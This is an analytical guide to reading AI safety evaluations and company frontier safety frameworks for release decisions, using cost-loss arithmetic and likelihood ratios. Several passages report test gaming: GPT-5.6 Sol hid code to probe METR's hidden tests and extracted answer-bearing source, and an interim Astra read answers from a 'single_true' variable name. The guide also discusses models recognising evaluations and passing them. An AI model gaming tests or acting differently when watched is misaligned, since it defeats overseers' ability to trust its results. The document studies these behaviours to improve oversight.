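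Before the results come in, anyone who commissions an evaluation or is about to receive one should write a page that names the decision and the alternatives (say, releasing a model to everyone in March or only to vetted customers), the results that would change the decision, and what will happen if the results don't settle it. This last item determines who bears the burden of proof. The developer bears it if the model stays restricted until somebody shows that it is safe, while the people who want to restrict the model bear it if the model will be released unless somebody shows that it is dangerous.

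The page should also set the scoring rule in advance. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it with several attempts per task instead of one and got about 0.72. Either rule is defensible, but a company that chooses one after seeing both scores is also choosing the result.

Sometimes the exercise shows that a test isn't worth running. If a company would release the model after a good score and also after a bad one, the test may be useful to researchers, but it won't affect the release.

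### When a precaution is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that releasing a model leads to a particular harm, L the loss if it does, C the cost of a precaution, and e the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, somebody pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p × L × (1 − e). The precaution is the better choice when

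C + p × L × (1 − e) < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × L × e > C.

Dividing by L × e gives the break-even probability, C/(L × e), above which the precaution is worth having. Meteorologists use the same reasoning, called the cost-loss model, to decide when a forecast justifies protecting a crop.

Two officials might be considering a proposal to delay a model's release for three months while its developer improves the filters. They agree that the model, if released now, has a 2% chance of contributing to a serious cyberattack on hospitals, and that the delay would prevent half the loss. The first official puts the loss at $10 billion because she gives more weight to the patients who would die. Her colleague puts it at $5 billion and gives more weight to what people would lose by waiting, including the chance for defenders to find software flaws with the model.

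| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay, C | $40 million | $150 million |
| Loss from an attack, L | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected loss prevented, p × L × e | $100 million | $50 million |
| Break-even probability, C/(L × e) | 0.8% | 6% |
| Decision at p = 2% | Delay | Release |

Both officials read the evidence the same way and apply the rule correctly. They would agree only if their shared estimate fell below 0.8% or rose above 6%, so an evaluation that moved it to 1% or 5% would not settle their disagreement. Unless a test could plausibly move the estimate past one of those thresholds, they would do better to argue about what three months of access is worth.

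The rule is easy to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any precaution by naming a large enough loss. With a loss of $1 trillion, even the second official's break-even probability falls to 0.03%. An opponent can argue against almost any precaution by inflating C, so the page should give reasons for both numbers. The rule also treats a certain cost of $40 million as equal to a 2% chance of losing $2 billion, but a government that couldn't afford the larger loss needn't treat them as equal. And it ignores that a minister can lift a delay but can't undo an epidemic. Estimating p from test results is a separate task.

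### The burden of proof in a small trial

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. In the invented trial described at the start, with 20 novices in each group, the confidence interval ran from 9 points lower with the model to 49 points higher. Suppose the developer and a regulator had agreed beforehand that a gain of 20 points would be serious. If the developer has to show that the gain is smaller than that, the model stays restricted, because the interval extends to 49. If the regulator has to show that the model helps at all, the model is released, because the interval includes zero.

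Both sides could have worked out much of this before recruiting anyone. With 20 people in each group and a success rate of about 25%, the interval extends roughly 27 points either side of the result. Even if the two groups did equally well, the developer would need about 37 people per group to show that the gain was under 20 points. A regulator who bears the burden of proof would usually fail to detect a real gain of 20 points with only 20 people per group. A small trial therefore benefits whoever doesn't bear the burden, which is a good reason to agree on the number of participants too.

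### What companies have written down

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to consider likelihood and severity together, and to leave a margin of safety because both are uncertain. It also acknowledges that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. Companies often use a model's capability as a stand-in for risk. Capability is easier to test, but it leaves out how likely anyone is to misuse the model.

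In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. None of the companies stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Some gave a severity, which is the L in the cost-loss rule. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

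Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and most relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful. OpenAI gave one of the few specific thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. It is met if a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace is sustained for several months. The companies did better at describing their go/no-go procedures, for which ten got at least half marks. An outsider can therefore often find out who will make a decision, but not what result would change it.

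These scores measure written promises, not conduct. The researchers also did the scoring at SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 came third. Still, anyone can look up the vague phrases in the frameworks.

Vague wording may even protect developers from fines. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A promise to consider safeguards "as appropriate" is hard to violate, so the law gives developers a reason to promise less.

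The reports that companies published alongside their models in 2025 had similar gaps. OpenAI concluded that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research model had solved 70% of them. OpenAI didn't say what share would have been sufficient. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently or completely help people through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon, but the company published results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its biology tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. The models may well have been safe, but readers couldn't tell whether a score ten points higher would have changed the companies' conclusions.

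OpenAI has since become more specific, at least about biology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a numerical "indicative threshold" for each of four tests related to OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
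| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI based all four thresholds on how human experts had done. It counted refusals as successes because a model with safety training may know answers that it won't give. Astra passed three of the four tests on that basis, and would have passed two without the adjustment. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, and said that further trials in real laboratories might change that conclusion. This is a clear improvement on 2025, though a reader still can't tell what two passes would have meant. OpenAI was less forthcoming about AI self-improvement. It reported that Astra had solved 78% of a set of research-debugging problems and was still below the threshold for High, but it didn't state the threshold in the text.

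### "Cannot rule out" and "not crossed"

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has no numerical cutoff. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It thus put the burden of proof on the claim that Astra was below the threshold, and took precautions while it collected more evidence. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did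 meet the threshold.

Someone who wanted a lower rating could have cited some of the results. Testers at the security company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of their seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, and it is not obvious that two targets count as "many". But Astra broke into the official release of that browser after a total of 41 hours and took over the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI chose the stricter reading of its own vague wording. That was probably the right choice, though a company can also benefit a little from announcing that its model is so powerful.

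Astra met the threshold, but OpenAI began releasing it two days later because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and then applied protective measures for both. The article argues that a single threshold at the top of the scale biases companies towards finding that a model hasn't crossed it, and it proposes intermediate warning levels. These seem sensible, since evidence just short of a single threshold otherwise has no formal consequence.

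Anthropic assesses less capable models partly by comparing them with more capable ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable one, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Fable 5. This saves work, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

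OpenAI and Anthropic have each demanded proof of safety in some cases and proof of danger in others. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Opus 4 in 2025 without being sure that the model required them. OpenAI decided that Astra needn't count as Critical in biology because it passed none of four tests, while acknowledging that three of the four thresholds had been difficult to set. A company can reasonably use different burdens of proof for different risks, for example because the precautions differ in cost, but it should say which it will use before the results arrive.

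### Moving a threshold after the result

Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. The old version described a model that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new one requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic called the change a clarification. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a critical review, objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and assumes that scarce expertise is the only obstacle that matters. It also notes that Anthropic's own policy calls the change a revision.

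In June, Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, yet it judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. That judgement would have been harder to defend under the old wording, although a well-resourced attacker isn't the same as a moderately resourced team. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the change, because "significantly help" is vague and the new version gives testers something more definite to look for. But an edit that makes a threshold clearer can also make it harder to reach, which the word "clarification" leaves out.

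Companies have to revise thresholds and tests when models reach the top of a scale, researchers learn more about how attacks happen, or tests turn out to be faulty. OpenAI found that some interim versions of Astra had worked out how many correct answers each question in a protein test had, from a variable name that included "single_true". It retired that test and one other, but first published Astra's results on both. Astra had scored 0% against a threshold of 30%, and 11% against a threshold of 90%, so anyone can see that retiring the tests didn't hide a score that reached the threshold.

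OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three High-level biology tests that Astra passed, because they may now be so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. That would leave one pass and one fail, which is harder to interpret. Before a new model produces that combination, OpenAI could say how it would interpret it.

As with prior beliefs, the best check on a revision is whether the company would have accepted the same reason if the change had made the result less welcome. The company should also publish the result under both the old and the new rule. Stelling and colleagues add that, without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its rules or weakened them.

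Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy for managing catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, explains that the new policy puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports.

Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, shows why a company might want this, because a yes-or-no result is not very informative when a model is too capable for most of the tests. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that one experimental setup achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task with a threshold of 100. Anthropic's finding that the model was below its next autonomy threshold rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people, and the company acknowledged a "gray zone" in which it could no longer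 simply rule the threshold out. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the release but thought the process was breaking down.

An overall assessment, however, gives outsiders no threshold to hold the company to. A Risk Report from Anthropic has a section on the benefits of the company's own frontier work, then weighs risks against benefits. The cost-loss rule supports this approach, because the calculation should include the benefits lost by holding back, but the company estimates those benefits itself and earns money from them.

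The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The best argument for such a condition is that a company that pauses alone may prevent very little harm. Using the first official's figures, suppose two companies are about to release similar models. If one delays and attackers turn to the other's model, the delay costs $40 million and might prevent only 10% of the loss, or $20 million. If both delay, the delays cost $80 million in total and might prevent 80% of the loss, or $160 million. Each company can therefore be right not to delay alone, even though both should delay together.

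That is also the best argument against the condition. Stelling and colleagues had found that earlier Anthropic and OpenAI policies contained clauses letting each company judge its safeguards relative to its competitors', and warned that measuring risk this way could weaken standards across the industry. To avoid this, a company could state in advance which competitors would have to delay before it would delay too.

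### How much evidence a law should need

Legislators have to decide who bears the burden of proof for a whole industry. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers want to pursue highly committal policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens. The paper also notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

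Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing certain models is a substantive rule, while a duty to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

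The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy, and they too called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues object that the article didn't specify what regulators should do about any of these, and that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that it didn't disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't make the argument wrong. The historical examples that Casper and colleagues give are all cases in which waiting did harm, and a fair count would include false alarms.

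The cost-loss rule partly supports both sides. A committal policy has a high C, which raises the probability needed to justify it. But a large enough L lowers that probability, so a costly policy doesn't always need strong evidence. The main difficulty is estimating p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think it isn't meaningful to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly general AI, because there are no past data to calibrate an estimate. If they are right, the rule can't settle whether to take costly precautions against that harm.

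Process rules are easier to defend, but their low burden is only part of the reason. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration practically negligible, but paperwork prevents an attack only if it changes somebody's decision. The two officials' 2% estimate might combine a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case the probability of an attack is 10%, with an 80% chance that it is harmless. A compulsory report would then reveal whether the model is dangerous.

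Without the report, the second official would release the model. If the report shows that the model is dangerous, he delays it, which prevents an expected loss of $250 million at a cost of $150 million. He gains $100 million in one case out of five, or $20 million on average. Without the report, the first official would delay the model. If the report shows that it is harmless, she releases it and saves $40 million in four cases out of five, or $32 million on average. Both should therefore support a reporting rule that costs $1 million, even though they disagree about the delay. A real report would be less reliable and so worth less, and worth nothing to an official who had already decided to ignore it.

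## Reading and weighing a mixed report

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, and an adviser often has to get it from a report whose results disagree. He can work through the report in five steps:

1. List every result, including any that the summary leaves out.
2. For each one, ask what somebody claimed, what the testers tested, and whether the two match.
3. Check how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability, how large the sample was, what they compared the result with, and which version of the model they used.
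4. Group the results that share a weakness.
5. Weigh what remains by its diagnosticity, meaning how much more probable a finding is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

This method is ordinary scientific reading done in a fixed order, and it has no experimental record of its own. The order matters because an adviser who starts by weighing the results will weigh the ones he remembers, which are usually those in the summary.

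### Listing the results

The list needs a row for each test, with the score, the page it came from and who ran the test. The adviser should take the rows from the body of the report and its appendices, then look for missing tests. Good places to start are the system card for the company's previous model and the framework in which the company named the risks it promised to assess. If the last card included a test and the new one doesn't, the test still gets a row, with a blank score, and the adviser can ask the company what happened to it.

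EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to a public collection of AI test results, warns readers not to treat a missing value as a low score or as evidence of safety. A missing value means only that nobody reported a result. The collection also separates developers' own results from independent ones. For one flagship model, outsiders had produced 69% of the results overall, but in some categories every result came from only one of these two sources. An adviser concerned about a particular risk should therefore check who tested for it.

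Only about 3% of the scores in the collection come with complete documentation of how the testers got them. Since nearly everybody leaves gaps, a gap is poor evidence that a company is hiding something, but it still makes the score harder to rely on.

### Whether the claim matches the test

The questions in the second step come from a Stanford policy brief, *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). The brief advises policymakers to ask exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the evidence supports the claim. Claims about something abstract, such as intelligence, need much more support than claims about something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic.

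Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that people with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. They find that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence of ability in specialised science generally, because the test covers only those three sciences and has no open-ended questions. It is very weak evidence that the model can reason at graduate level, which is the claim developers like to make.

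To judge the match, Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity. If a company claims that its model can't help novices make a virus because it did badly on a virology quiz, the adviser could ask:

- Do the questions cover every important stage of the work? (content validity)
- Do scores on the quiz agree with an established measure, such as success in a laboratory? (criterion validity)
- Does the quiz measure knowledge of virology, or skill at quizzes? (construct validity)
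- Would the result hold for real users, who have weeks to spend and other tools? (external validity)
- What will happen if people act on the score? (consequential validity)

Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings of GPQA subjective, and two careful readers could disagree about a borderline case. The questions are most useful for finding a wide gap.

Batalis shows that a small change in a question's format can change what it measures. Many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick it from a list of London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both questions test geography, but they provide different evidence about what a person knows. She adds that a well-designed test can still fail to support a broader claim, so pointing this out isn't a criticism of the test.

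A mismatch should make a result count for less, but it is rarely a reason to discard the result. Nobody can run a test that perfectly matches the question of whether a model helps someone release a pathogen, so every result on that subject requires an inference, which the adviser should write down beside the result. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains its inference well. It concludes that the existing tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests could reveal only a limited amount either way. Yet it considers Anthropic's decision to activate stronger protections largely justified, because the tests did make the danger plausible. Someone who wanted strong evidence of danger before adding protections could accept the same reading of the tests and reject the decision.

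### Which omissions should lower confidence

For the third step, an adviser can use *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its questions cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, how they elicited the model's performance, how the model did, how people did, and how the company interpreted the results. The standard is for benchmarks, but most of its questions also make sense for other tests.

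The omissions below should lower an adviser's confidence most. Some weaken only reassuring results.

| Missing from the report | What might have gone wrong | Results it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards active during the test | The model refused questions it could have answered | Reassuring |
| Elicitation methods | Poor prompts or tools held the model back | Reassuring |
| Exact model version | The company released a stronger or weaker one | Both |
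| Number of questions and runs, and the uncertainty | Chance produced the difference | Both |
| Human scores or another comparison | Nobody can tell whether 60% is high | Both |
| How graders marked answers, and how far they agreed | The score depends on who did the marking | Both |
| What result would have changed the conclusion | The company settled on an interpretation afterwards | Both |

Poor elicitation is a reason to doubt a low score but not a high one. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers elicit too little from their models and don't share enough for outsiders to tell how much difference this makes. McCaslin and colleagues add that some reports give results only for models with safeguards in place, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be after a successful jailbreak.

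Readers can misjudge a model in either direction if they overlook which version was tested. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of one Anthropic model that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. An alarming result from that test would partly concern a version the public can't use, though it would still matter for Anthropic's own use of the model.

Testers also change the tests. To evaluate its o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory protocols, into open-ended questions. OpenAI had a good reason, which was to make the test harder and more realistic, but o3's score is not directly comparable with another model's score on the original.

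When companies have to withhold details that could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from it. An omission covered by such a statement should reduce confidence in a report less than an unexplained one. STREAM also asks companies to report notable disagreements over interpretation and how long staff had to consider the results before release. An adviser needs this information less than a comparison group, but staff given an afternoon to interpret a hundred tests would have had little time for each.

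STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. A company could answer every question on the list about a bad test, but readers would then have a fair chance of noticing that it was bad.

### Anthropic's advice to people who build tests

Anthropic wrote its November 2026 post for people who design evaluations, but an adviser can turn the recommendations into questions. Anthropic defines the basic question of a safety evaluation as whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. Ryan reports that the company gives testers three priorities: decide what to measure before testing, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty so that readers can tell an improvement from noise.

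Testers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, and even an accurate grader can badly distort the measured rate of something rare. If 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, the measured harmful share will be 6.7% (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05). Most of that figure comes from harmless answers flagged by mistake. If the true rate halves to 1% in the next model, the measured rate falls only to about 5.9%, and a reader would conclude that the company had made hardly any progress.

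Anthropic also recommends measuring both how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones, because a developer can improve either number by making the other worse. Tests should include long conversations, since people extract harmful material by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Measurement specialists and subject experts should design the tests together. In separate guidance on building evaluations, Anthropic advises testers to split a complicated judgement into several pass-or-fail questions and to access the model in a way that matches the risk they are making claims about.

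That last piece of advice can conflict with safe testing. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This was a sensible precaution, but an adviser who sees a low score should ask whether the model was tested without the internet access its users will give it.

Anthropic doesn't always meet its own standard. The day before it published the post, cheema complained that the company's system card for Mythos 5.2 left unclear even how common evaluation awareness was in the audits. The advice is still good, and outsiders can fairly criticise Anthropic's next report if it falls short.

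### One model and three time horizons

METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon show why it helps to establish what a number measures before judging whether it is right. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon measures how long the tasks would take a person, not how long the model runs.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways.

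| METR counts cheating as | Estimate | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks the model completes within the rules? |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does it do when it doesn't cheat? |
| A success | Over 270 hours | None given | How long are the tasks on which it gets a passing score by any means? |

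A manager who wants to hand the model a software project should care most about the 11.3-hour figure, because work that only looks finished is no use to her. But this figure may understate the model's ability, because an attempt that ended in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats, so the manager's own instructions could produce a different result.

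The 71-hour estimate leaves out the attempts in which the model cheated. This would work if the model cheated at random, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong model. The upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate rules out almost nothing above 13 hours.

The last figure reflects a real ability to find and use flaws, so an official who worries about AI agents that break rules to reach a goal might prefer it. But those flaws were in METR's tests, and the figure doesn't measure how far the model would get in a setting with different flaws or none. It is also well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

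Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares METR's results for GPT-5.6 to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone in bare feet and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots. Readings that far apart are a reason to doubt the scale, which is why METR called none of the numbers robust.

The adviser's list should put the three estimates in one row because they come from the same attempts at the same tasks. A company that quotes only the 11.3-hour estimate, which Transformer describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, is choosing a scoring rule for its readers, and so is a campaigner who quotes only the 270-hour estimate. The long-term trend and the other scores that OpenAI supplied need their own rows because METR based its conclusion on them.

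### Results that share a weakness

Five reassuring tests may not be much stronger evidence than one, because they could all be wrong for the same reason. The adviser can look for such a reason by asking what single fact would invalidate several results at once. For example, the testers may have used the same harness, the same AI grader, or a version of the model with the same safety training in every test.

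Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, is currently the most important weakness shared by tests of behaviour. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

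Suppose 90% of harmless models and 30% of dangerous ones pass a test of behaviour. A pass is then three times as probable from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. If five such tests were independent, five passes would be 243 times (3⁵) as probable from a harmless model, and an official who had put the chance of danger at 30% could lower it to about 0.2%.

Now suppose that one dangerous model in five recognises every test and behaves well, while the others pass each test only 12.5% of the time. Dangerous models still pass any single test 30% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so each test on its own is as informative as before. But about 20% of dangerous models now pass all five, compared with 59% of harmless ones (0.9⁵). Five passes are about three times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, the same ratio as for a single pass, so the official should lower her estimate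 only to about 13%.

Alarming results can share a weakness too. High scores on several biology benchmarks may all come from written questions, so they would all overstate the danger if the main obstacle is hands-on lab work. The four successes in GAO's chatbot test all depended on the skill of the same investigators.

A review can also repeat a weakness of the report it examines. Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report using only the report itself. Outside experts can usefully catch bad reasoning that way, but they can't catch a wrong number in the underlying data. If they agree with the company, an adviser has a second opinion about the argument but no second measurement. METR expects later reviews to have different terms.

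### Weighing by diagnosticity

The usual measure of diagnosticity is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the finding if the model is dangerous ÷ probability of the finding if it is harmless.

To update an estimate, the reader multiplies the old odds by this ratio. The test in earlier examples flagged 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, so an alarm has a ratio of 8. An alarm therefore moves the official who started at 5% from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 8 to 19, which is the 30% she reached before.

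Her colleague, who started at 50%, disagrees with her about how likely the model is to be dangerous but accepts the same ratio. An adviser can therefore tell both that the alarm counts eight to one in favour of danger, without taking a side on their starting beliefs. The adviser should also work out what a negative result would mean. The test raises no alarm 20% of the time for a dangerous model and 90% of the time for a harmless one, so a negative result counts 4.5 to 1 in favour of harmlessness, which is decent evidence but weaker than an alarm.

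A vivid finding can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If a model writes a fluent and frightening account of how a disease spreads, but nearly every current model could do the same, the transcript is little help in telling a dangerous model from a harmless one. A failure on a test that did a poor job of eliciting the model's abilities has the same problem, since a capable model would probably have failed it too. Analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique from intelligence work, sets out such comparisons in a matrix.

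For most AI tests, nobody knows how probable a given result is from a dangerous model or from a safe one. Testers have few models that everyone agrees are dangerous, so the adviser has to rely on specialists' estimates. A made-up ratio of the two probabilities can give a guess false authority. But an adviser who says only that a result is "concerning" has also made a judgement that nobody can check. If he writes that he thinks the result is about three times as probable from a dangerous model as from a safe one, a colleague can ask why it isn't one and a half.

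How diagnostic a result is also depends on which hypotheses a decision-maker compares. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and told METR. METR unexpectedly took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also detect something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power.

METR found this result reassuring, but it would have read the opposite result differently, as an honest reader should. It said that it could become more concerned if future models displayed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Still, catching a model that cheats openly is only modest evidence that a company could catch one that carefully hides its cheating.

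Newer models seem to cheat less. The startup Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. This is strong evidence that Astra doesn't cheat as openly as Gemini, but much weaker evidence that it has stopped cheating, since a model that had learned to cheat unnoticed would also score low. Monitoring that the model can't detect, or an examination of its internal workings, would distinguish between those two possibilities better than another test of the same kind.

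### What the biology trial can and can't separate

The laboratory trial that CSIS compared with a study of written protocols is the largest public trial of its kind, and its results were mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

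The trial does well on most of the checks. The researchers registered their plan in advance, assessors didn't know who had used AI, and the models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. It is less clear how well participants drew out the models' abilities. Everyone had four hours of training with AI, and those in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and reagents. An expert might have got better answers, which would be a flaw in a test of what the models can do but is realistic in a test of how much they help novices.

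The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

Nine successes provide only limited evidence about the effect of AI. The groups were almost the same size, so if AI made no difference, each success had about an even chance of coming from either group. If AI doubled the success rate, about two in three successes should have come from the AI group, and if it quadrupled the rate, about four in five. The observed result, four of nine successes in the AI group, has a probability of about 25% with no effect, 10% with a doubling and 1.7% with a fourfold gain. It is therefore about 2.4 times as likely with no effect as with a doubling, and about 15 times as likely as with a fourfold gain.

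Other results looked better for AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but that comparison leaves out people who gave up, and the tool they were given may have affected whether they stayed. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

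All these findings come from the same participants, so an adviser shouldn't multiply their ratios as if each were a separate study. Hong and colleagues instead pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this unplanned analysis because so few participants finished the tasks that the planned comparisons had little statistical power.

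To see what the estimate separates, the adviser can put the interval on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are equally far from no effect. The natural logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.30 and 0.96. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve, its centre is halfway between them, at 0.33, and its standard deviation is the width divided by 3.92, or 0.32. The relative support for any true effect is the height of the curve at that point:

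support = exp(−½ × ((log of the effect − 0.33) ÷ 0.32)²).

| True effect on the success rate | Logarithm | Standard deviations from the centre | Relative support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (× 1) | 0 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| Doubled (× 2) | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| Quadrupled (× 4) | 1.39 | 3.27 | 0.005 |

The likelihood ratio of no effect to a doubling is 0.59 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.1, so someone who thought them equally probable before seeing the estimate should still think them about equally probable. The likelihood of either is more than 100 times that of a fourfold gain.

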